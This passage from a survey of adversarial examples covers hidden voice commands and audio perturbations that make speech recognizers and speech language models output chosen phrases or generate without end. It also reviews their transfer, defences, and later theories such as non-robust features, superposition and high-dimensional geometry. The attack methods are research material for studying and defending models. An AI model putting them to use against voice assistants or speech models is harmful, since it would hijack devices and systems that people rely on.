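The attack worked well only for "OK Google". People understood the obfuscated version of "call 911" more often than the normal one, but the phones recognized it much less often. Carlini and colleagues had thought this obfuscated recording was unintelligible. They point out that people who already know what a recording says are poor judges of whether others can understand it, and that Americans may be especially ready to recognize this phrase.

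They also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer, with full knowledge of its parameters. Sphinx keeps only 13 coefficients for every 160 new audio samples, which gives an attacker a lot of freedom. Using gradient descent to copy the features of a spoken command worked no better than the first method. They succeeded when they instead aimed only for the sequence of speech sounds that the model has to find, and made each sound much shorter than in real speech. Shortening the sounds makes them harder for people to understand but has fairly little effect on Sphinx.

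Sphinx recognized one such command in 82 of 100 playings. Only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners conveyed the meaning of a hidden command, compared with 74% for normal speech. When the researchers placed a hidden command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the microphone was half a metre from the loudspeaker in a quiet room and the researchers had spent 32 hours fitting the sound to that loudspeaker. Sphinx also used a hidden Markov model rather than a neural network, so its failures are not evidence about why neural networks have adversarial examples.

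Transcription may also be too strict a test of human understanding. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that people often know more about what they perceive than they can report, so comparing their explicit answers with a machine's can misjudge how much human and machine perception overlap. They examined this for hidden commands in five experiments modelled on psychophysics.

Hidden commands differ from adversarial examples in what the attacker has to preserve. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, the attacker looks for any sound $x$, from the set of sounds that a person would not recognize as speech, for which the recognizer outputs the chosen text $y$:

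$$f(x) = y.$$

An audio adversarial example starts from an existing recording $x$, and the attacker needs $f(x + \delta) = y$ with a $\delta$ so small that a listener still hears the original. Hidden commands have no original to resemble, so Carlini and Wagner compare them to the fooling images of 2014, which had none either. In 2016, Carlini's group stressed that its hidden commands worked through the air, while image attacks had altered electronic files. The group knew of no image attack that worked through a camera, though Kurakin's group published one that July.

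### Defences against hidden commands

The simplest defence is for the phone to beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker would have difficulty masking a beep, but expected users to get used to such signals and ignore them. The phone could also make the user solve an audio CAPTCHA, a spoken puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, but Google's speech recognition transcribed more than two thirds of Google's puzzles perfectly.

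They had more success degrading the sound. Obfuscated commands contain barely enough information for a recognizer, so losing a little more should affect their recognition more than that of normal speech. Deleting a random 8% of the samples reduced the share of obfuscated commands that Google transcribed correctly from 41.74% to 26.60%, and lowered accuracy on normal speech by only about one percentage point. Deleting 20% reduced the share to 7.49% but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points.

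The best defence was a simple classifier, which detected 99.8% of the obfuscated commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. But the researchers had trained it on commands made with the same black-box method as the test commands, and it caught only 69.3% of those made for Sphinx. They had not designed any of the commands to evade these defences, and they acknowledge that an attacker might. Defensive distillation had looked just as strong on images until someone adapted the attack to it.

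### Slight changes to real speech

In July 2017, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, made small changes to recorded speech that disrupted a deep recurrent recognizer. The usual measure of a recognizer's performance is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct text. Like an image's label, it changes in jumps. *Houdini* multiplies it by a smooth factor:

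$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x, y) - g(x, \hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big] \times \ell(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $g$ is the network's score for a text, $y$ the correct text, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one and $\ell$ the word error rate. The factor rises towards 1 as the wrong text pulls ahead, so an attacker can follow its gradient. With the smallest of four limits on the perturbation, this attack caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack on the CTC loss. About 100 listeners told the altered recordings from the originals in 53.73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

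Targeted attacks were much less successful. The network's output moved towards the target text when the target sounded like the original, but when the target sounded very different, the output was wrong without resembling it. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seem much harder on speech than on images.

Carlini and Wagner overturned this conclusion six months later, in January 2018. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each at random, and made DeepSpeech output the exact phrase every time. The method is close to the L-BFGS search of 2013. It minimizes

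$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-loss}(x + \delta, t)$$

for the target phrase $t$, with a cap on the loudest change. Whenever the search succeeds, the attacker lowers the cap and continues. The gradient runs through the feature calculation as well as the network, and the search adjusts the whole recording at once, whereas the Sphinx attack had worked one frame at a time.

They measured distortion in decibels, comparing the largest change to any sample with the recording's largest sample:

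$$dB_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

This is the max norm on a logarithmic scale. At −31 dB, the largest change is about 2.8% of the peak, comparable to a shift of seven of the 256 brightness levels in an image.

| Original and aim | Average distortion | Largest change, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, to a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech, to a chosen phrase, refined loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
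| Speech, to 50 characters of text a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music, to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech, to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The refined loss ignores characters that are already right, much as Carlini and Wagner's 2016 image attack stopped once the target class was far enough ahead. It guarantees success only against a simpler way of reading text from the network's output. Carlini and Wagner call the changes nearly inaudible, but Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) write in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily notice the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks. Their method uses auditory masking, which hides the changes behind louder sounds in the recording. It kept the success rate at 100%, and people in a listening study could hardly detect the changes.

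Without access to gradients, it is much harder to make a speech recognizer output a chosen sentence than a chosen label. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used a search that needed no access to the model's parameters, and made a classifier of short spoken commands give a chosen wrong answer 87% of the time. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) applied the same kind of search to recognizers of full sentences. They tried only to cause errors, not to produce chosen phrases, but the word error rate still rose by just 8 to 20 percentage points.

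### One-step attacks on sound

Carlini and Wagner also tried FGSM, the one-step attack that Goodfellow's group had derived from the linear explanation, but it could not make the network output a chosen phrase. They plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from a recording, one in the FGSM direction and one towards an adversarial example that the iterative attack had found. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction. But it soon levelled off, far above the value at which the network outputs the phrase, while the loss along the other line kept falling. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, though iterative attacks did so with less distortion.

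They present this as preliminary evidence that "linearity does not hold" for audio. But the contrast with images is weaker than it seems, because FGSM's successes on images were mostly untargeted, and one step rarely produced a chosen ImageNet label either. Comparing untargeted attacks is fairer, and FGSM worked on both images and audio in that setting. A chosen sentence is also much harder to produce than a chosen label. If a method got each of 20 characters right 90% of the time, independently, it would get the whole phrase right only 12% of the time.

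The iterative attack reached every target, which is a bigger problem for the linear explanation. That explanation implies that more nonlinear models should resist such attacks, and DeepSpeech is not even piecewise linear, because it takes logarithms in its feature step and multiplies signals together in its recurrent units.

The part of the explanation about many small changes adding up still fits audio. An attacker can slightly change tens of thousands of samples in a few seconds of sound, and Carlini and Wagner observed that longer recordings were easier to turn into a given phrase. However, they suggest a different reason, which is that a long recording contains more speech sounds. The attacker can silence the unwanted ones, which takes very little distortion, and reuse the rest.

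### Songs through the air

Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. They could make examples that withstood a little added noise by averaging over random noise during the search, but this raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly tripling its amplitude. They could also make examples that withstood MP3 compression by approximating the compression during the search, but this raised the distortion by about 15 dB, to roughly six times the amplitude.

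Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs that still worked when played across a room. They attacked Kaldi, a recognizer that combines a deep network with a hidden Markov model. They combined 26 songs with 12 commands to make over 200 altered songs. When they fed the files directly to Kaldi, it recognized every word of every command. The songs were 14 to 18.6 dB stronger than the changes made to them. Yuan's group describe this as a perturbation of less than 4%, which is a share of the power. The change is 12–20% in amplitude, which is closer to how the image papers measure it. Of 204 listeners, between 15% and 28% noticed something abnormal, depending on the type of music, and nobody made out a word of a command.

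The researchers added random noise to the song during the search so that the command would still be recognized when played over the air, a principle Athalye's group had already used on images. To test this, the researchers played two commands through three loudspeakers, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Success rates were 60–96%. These are percentages of words recognized correctly, so they overstate how often Kaldi recognized the whole command.

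The changes were also far larger. The songs were less than 2 dB stronger than the changes, so the added sound had about 70% of the song's power. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal. Many blamed the loudspeaker or a radio, and again nobody recognized a command. These songs fall between the two kinds of attack because they start from a real recording, as an adversarial example does, but most listeners noticed the change.

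Qin's group made progress on this in 2019, with perturbations that remained effective after realistic distortions, but they tested them only in simulated rooms.

### Transfer between recognizers

The early evidence on transfer was mixed. When Cisse's group played a few altered recordings to a phone, Google's recognizer garbled them badly, though it had transcribed the originals almost correctly. Yuan's group tried three commands on products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time on both its transcription service and its phone app, while "airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time on the service and never on the app. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech, but they were able to alter ten of them further so that both DeepSpeech and Kaldi recognized the command.

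Abdullah and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data, differing only in their random starting points, and made 17,243 adversarial examples meant to be transcribed as chosen phrases. None produced the chosen phrase on another copy, and neither did any of 239,968 examples made with PGD, the iterative attack of 2017. Examples failed to transfer even between copies with the same starting point, because small differences in the order of calculations on graphics processors had led to different networks. Some did transfer when the target was one of the network's next-best guesses for the original recording. When the target was the second most likely text, 6.5% of examples with little distortion transferred, as did 40% of those with more. For the third most likely text, the figures were 3.0% and 31%.

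This is closer to the results for images than it looks. Targeted ImageNet examples made for one network had also rarely transferred to others, even though they had to produce only a label, not a whole sentence. *SoK* did not test whether its examples caused other errors. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that transfer is so unlikely, citing the songs that worked on iFLYTEK, and suggests that the examples were too closely fitted to one model.

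Olivier and Raj studied untargeted attacks, which cause any transcription error, separately from targeted attacks, which produce a chosen phrase. Both transferred better between recognizers that shared training. Between recognizers trained separately, untargeted attacks caused some errors, but targeted attacks almost never transferred. They transferred partially between versions of wav2vec2, a model that learns from unlabelled speech before engineers fine-tune it to produce text. Audio altered to fool one fine-tuned version also raised another version's word error rate to 80–84%.

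### Models that take speech as input in 2026

Many organizations now fine-tune a public speech model on their own data and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects the models. They used four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, to create untargeted perturbations, then tested the perturbed recordings on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. No sample changed by more than about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the attacker had never queried the private models.

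Ordinary adversarial training during fine-tuning lowered the error under attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues reduced it to 27.8% by also training on examples made for the fixed public model, which is the one an attacker can use. Ensemble adversarial training had used a similar approach for images in 2017. However, their defence raised the error on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knows the defence can train a substitute in the same way, and examples made for such substitutes still caused error rates of 37–49%.

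Other models now answer speech without a separate transcription step, which gives attackers new aims. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) uses PGD to perturb ordinary recordings so that a speech language model keeps producing audio up to its length limit, which wastes computing power. The paper tests the attack on three open models.

Compression, which researchers had studied as a defence, may not protect these models either. *WaveGuard* (2021) had argued that filtering the input works better for speech than for images, because an attack on speech must produce the chosen text in every frame both before and after filtering, whereas an attack on an image has to preserve only one label. But *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes perturbations that survive lossy compression because the attack creates them in the compressed representation, the part of the signal that compression is designed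 to keep.

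## 2018 to 2026: later explanations and what they keep of the early ones

According to the early explanations, an adversarial example is a sign that the network has learned badly. Its function is too nonlinear or too linear, or it has overfitted. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the network may instead have learned patterns that really do predict the label, but that people don't notice and a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features.

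### Learning from mislabelled images

Their definition of a feature is very broad. It is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, which means that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

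$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma \ge 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. One example is the faint brightness clue in the 2015 task with vertical and horizontal lines. Ordinary training uses any useful feature to lower the loss, whether or not the feature is robust.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong:

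1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to alter the image so that the network gives it that class. The perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 0.5, a root-mean-square change of about two brightness levels.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

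One version used random targets. The other gave every class the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog". The researchers repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
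| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call every ordinary dog a frog and get nothing right. This one got 43.7% right, when guessing would give 10%. It must have learned to recognize frogs from the perturbations added to pictures of dogs, so those perturbations must contain something that pictures of real frogs also contain.

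A second experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Sabour's group had attacked networks in much the same way in 2015. The altered image has the training image's features that the adversarially trained network uses. Its other features come from the unrelated image, so they don't help predict the label. As a control, the researchers did the same with an ordinary network's activations.

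| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Attacked, L2 norm 0.25 | Attacked, L2 norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

With the right images, ordinary training therefore produces a moderately robust network, though adversarial training still does much better.

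These results count against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture that overfitting causes the adversarial examples of deep networks. A pattern that reflects accidents of the training set would not help a new network with test images. But the tilted boundary itself survives, with a different cause. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that are normally distributed around the averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier labels an image by the sign of

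$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu,$$

which gives a large weight to any direction in which the classes differ slightly but consistently. Suppose that a picture has two values. The first, $u$, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, $v$, averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only $u$ is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only $v$ is right 98% of the time. The best classifier uses the score $u + 200v$ and is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary passes within 0.025 of the average picture, $(1, 0.02)$. It has tilted until it lies almost along the $u$ axis, as in Tanay and Griffin's example, except that here the tilt buys accuracy.

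The account also covers linear models without extra assumptions, since $v$ is as useful to a linear classifier as to a deep one. The words that spammers copied from ordinary mail in 2004 were features of this kind, because they predicted legitimate mail well until spammers used them.

This explanation would also account for transfer. Networks trained on similar data should find similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network should reverse it for others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images altered for the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five is a small sample, but the result suggests that adversarial examples may transfer because networks learn from similar data, which could replace the 2014 idea that all networks resemble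 one linear classifier.

The theory of non-robust features explains less about random noise. Noise rarely lines up with any one pattern, but calculating how much larger than an attack the noise must be to change the classification requires the geometric analysis of 2016. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that networks with random weights are vulnerable, which non-robust features cannot explain because such networks have not learned anything from data.

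### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that some of the accuracy came from features that people can see. For example, a perturbation towards "frog" may make a picture slightly greener. If the targets are random, nothing else in the picture predicts the label, so a network could learn from this faint trace. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten linear features that are provably robust. After training on the random-target set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so visible features explain a good part of that result. After training on the set with the next class as target, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the 43.7% accuracy from that set, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed it to rule out this kind of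 leakage.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that one can also make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. To fool a network $f$ into answering $t$ for an image of class $y$, this attack minimizes

$$\text{loss}(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{loss}(f_i, x', y),$$

where $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are ten other networks trained on the same task. The second term keeps those ten networks right about the image, which discourages any change that they would all take for a sign of class $t$. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network, and also used them to repeat the relabelling experiment with the next class as target.

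| Attack on a CIFAR-10 network | Fools that network | Gets the same answer from a new network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The attack succeeded on almost every image, so errors that only one network makes are common. In 2016 Liu's group had seen a region near one photograph where only VGG-16 was wrong.

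Nakkiran's second example revives overfitting as an explanation for adversarial examples. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its classification of almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the training set, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin had done much the same with a support vector machine and a few pictures of pure noise.

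Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary data, which fits the link they had found between these two properties. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial examples come from features and others don't. It calls the others "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

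A more awkward objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition is vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. If we add to any robust feature a function that is zero on all natural images but changes sharply right beside them, the sum predicts the label exactly as well as before, but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised a related problem, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that their experiments show something stronger than their definition captures. Unlike the claim that non-robust features exist under this definition, the claim that ordinary attacks exploit patterns another network can learn from could be refuted by observation, and so far it has held for PGD.

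### Three features in two dimensions

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but other researchers have studied how a network stores the features it uses. They often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction, and that its activations for an image are a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as most features are absent from most images.

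Suppose that a layer has two units and stores three features in directions 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activations are $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. The next layer reads off the first feature by taking the dot product with its direction:

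$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. They are zero when only the first feature is present. The other two readings are then negative, and rectified linear units set them to zero, so the layer loses no information. Suppose the network counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, and an image contains only the first feature, with $a_1 = 0.8$. Adding the second feature at a strength of 0.35 lowers the first feature's reading to 0.625, which is still above the threshold. Adding the third at the same strength lowers it to 0.45, and the network misses the first feature even though $a_1$ is still 0.8.

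With more features, the attacker can activate more of them, each more weakly. If 200 other features overlap with the target by 0.05 each, activating each one by 0.05 shifts the target's reading by $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. This is the sum $\varepsilon m n$ from the linear explanation of 2014, with overlaps in place of weights. Superposition therefore keeps that explanation's central arithmetic and its prediction that random noise does little because its contributions mostly cancel. It also offers a reason why a network would respond to many irrelevant things.

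In the example, the overlap lets a perturbation of the three strengths with an L2 norm of 1 shift a reading by at most $\sqrt{1 + 1/4 + 1/4} = 1.22$, compared with 1 for features at right angles. When $k$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, this maximum is $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions and only 1.4 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that ResNet-18 reads from 512 units. A single layer with so little overlap can't account for the tiny perturbations that fool ImageNet networks. The effect would have to build up from layer to layer, and as with the Lipschitz bounds of 2013, it reaches its maximum only if the worst directions of successive layers line up.

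### Does superposition control robustness?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer four lines of evidence that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. The first is that superposition could explain much of what researchers already knew. It would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they would activate many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It would also explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy, since a network with less overlap can store fewer features. This first line of evidence is the weakest of the four because several theories fit the same facts.

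The second and third come from a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. The network uses more superposition when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and it can store more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. They measured superposition by the number of features stored per hidden unit, and vulnerability by how much a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input could increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

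They then added adversarial examples to the training. The resulting networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per unit, so in the toy model, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. The ordinary networks had, on average, about twice as much interference between features. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

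The fourth line of evidence concerns ResNet18 on ImageNet, where nobody can count the features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With the same number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and the accuracy increased with the strength of the attack used in training. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and can't think of another explanation. But adversarial training may also make the activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

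They also counted the features that the autoencoder found active in the last stage of the network. The average rose from 126 for clean photographs to 351 for those altered with PGD, as one would expect if the attack works by activating many overlapping features. It rose only to 128 for photographs altered with FGSM.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbations should succeed. Each input in their artificial task is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network squeezes the inputs through a narrow layer with weights $W_e$ and reads off each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. The best perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

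$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

If the directions overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the one given by the formula. This close match is not very surprising, because the network has no nonlinear units. It is a linear classifier written as two matrices, so its gradient points in the best direction everywhere.

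The experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more informative. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to one another. In that case 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

The arrangement of the features also determined how many adversarial examples transferred between networks. When inputs occurred independently, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of adversarial examples transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs occurred in pairs, and to 98% when a pattern of correlations across all the classes led the networks to nearly the same arrangement. Like Ilyas's group, Stevinson and colleagues trace transfer to the data, but in their account the exploited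 directions need not be patterns that predict the label. In this task, the evidence for an unrelated class doesn't help determine whether $j$ or $k$ is ahead. The theory is also compatible with Nakkiran's examples, since a network may have some overlaps that no other network shares.

The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would shift the scores of the classes it did not target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-unit network, so interference in the last layer is not necessary for adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that superposition is sufficient.

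They also report that stronger weight decay compresses the network's activations into fewer dimensions and raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularization may create vulnerabilities. Tanay and Griffin had found in 2018 that stronger weight decay made a small network harder to fool. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps, not how large a perturbation they need.

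Linear classifiers are the clearest evidence that superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The logistic regression that Goodfellow's group fooled in 2014 had one output and no hidden layer in which features could overlap. To show that superposition contributes to adversarial examples in deep networks, researchers would have to vary it in a real network, hold everything else fixed, and see whether robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method for this exists.

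Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two theories about features. In this account, adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features, made 30 strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at two of these levels.

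The experiment's design made this perfect match likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so leaving out a weak one added very little to the reconstruction error. By a rough calculation, the permitted perturbation was also several times as large as any weak feature could be, so an attack could swamp it. The toy network only reconstructs its input and has no labels, so none of its features can be useful in Ilyas's sense. Elimadi calls the setup an approximation and suggests repeating the test on real networks with sparse autoencoders.

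### Errors on a sphere

The other family of explanations concerns the space in which images lie. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied the artificial task of telling points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it, in 500 dimensions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) reports that Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occur on the data manifold itself, here the spheres.

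The reason is a property of spheres in many dimensions. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere with a radius of 1, and that its errors form a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions the cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator and is far from most points; a point on the equator is about 1.27 away. In 500 dimensions the height of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500} = 0.045$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. The cap then starts at a height of $2.33 \times 0.045$, or about 0.10, and a typical point is only about that far from an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

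By a classical theorem, among all regions with the same share of the sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. No other shape of error region would therefore keep more points far from an error. Reducing the error rate also helps little. With one error in a million points, a typical point is still only about 0.21 from the cap.

This effect, called concentration of measure, explains the puzzle that led Szegedy's group to propose pockets. An accurate classifier can have errors close to almost every input even if all its errors lie in a single connected region. The effect also reproduces the $\sqrt{d}$ rule for noise, since a random step moves a point only slightly towards the cap. It also applies to linear models, because a flat boundary cuts off exactly such a cap. But it doesn't explain transfer, because two classifiers could have their caps in different places.

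Other papers of 2018, including *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* and *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended the argument beyond spheres. Ilyas and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, for some data distributions, any decision boundary lies close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust.

Natural photographs are probably not distributed like that. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers can train reasonably robust networks on standard datasets. In their experiment, adversarial training raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 5% to 9%, but the share of images classified correctly under the stronger attack rose from zero to 71%. If the error rate alone determined how close the errors are, the less accurate network should have been easier to fool. A proof about every possible classifier would also have to apply to human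 viewers, who recognize the altered pictures easily.

### Directions that lead off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that a classifier can label every natural image correctly and still have adversarial examples, because robustness requires it to be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the data manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has very few. The difference between these two dimensions, called the codimension, is the number of independent directions in which an attacker can leave the manifold.

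This extends the boundary-tilting account by counting the directions in which a boundary may tilt. It also raises a difficulty for adversarial training, which teaches the network to be right only within balls around the training images. These balls can miss most of the space near the data. If the data lie on a line and the balls along it just touch, they fill two thirds of a tube of the same radius in three dimensions. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, they fill only 2.3% of it in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. If the data instead form a flat 20-dimensional sheet in that space, with just-touching balls on a grid, the balls fill about $10^{-33}$ of the region within one radius of the sheet.

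A nearest neighbour classifier has less trouble, because the region it assigns to each training image extends far off the manifold. For two parallel flat $k$-dimensional sheets, one per class, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method that is right only inside the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training images as nearest neighbour to guarantee the same robustness. For $k = 20$, that is about 1,000 times.

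The proof assumes that a network does not generalize to the gaps between the balls. Real networks do to some extent, and in 2014 training on FGSM examples protected unseen test digits. Goodfellow's group had also fooled nearest neighbour classifiers, whose guarantee requires a dense sample of the manifold that real datasets may not provide.

In the same paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain why robustness in one norm doesn't carry over to another. For two spheres of radius 1 and 2 around the same centre in 500 dimensions, the boundary that stays as far as possible from both in the L2 norm is a sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 from each. The best boundary in the max norm comes within an L2 distance of 0.073 of the inner sphere. Mądry's MNIST network resists max-norm attacks, but its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks, and other researchers had said that it overfitted to the max norm.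 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use their result to defend the network, arguing that it did exactly what it was trained to do.

Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were no easier to attack, even though they had more than 39,000 extra dimensions and almost no new variety. This is close to a test of whether codimension is decisive, because if it were, adding dimensions without adding new kinds of picture should make a classifier easier to fool. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do find that some methods are less sensitive to codimension than others. Their theory doesn't explain why separately trained networks go wrong in the same directions off the manifold, so explaining transfer also requires an appeal to the data or to shared architecture.

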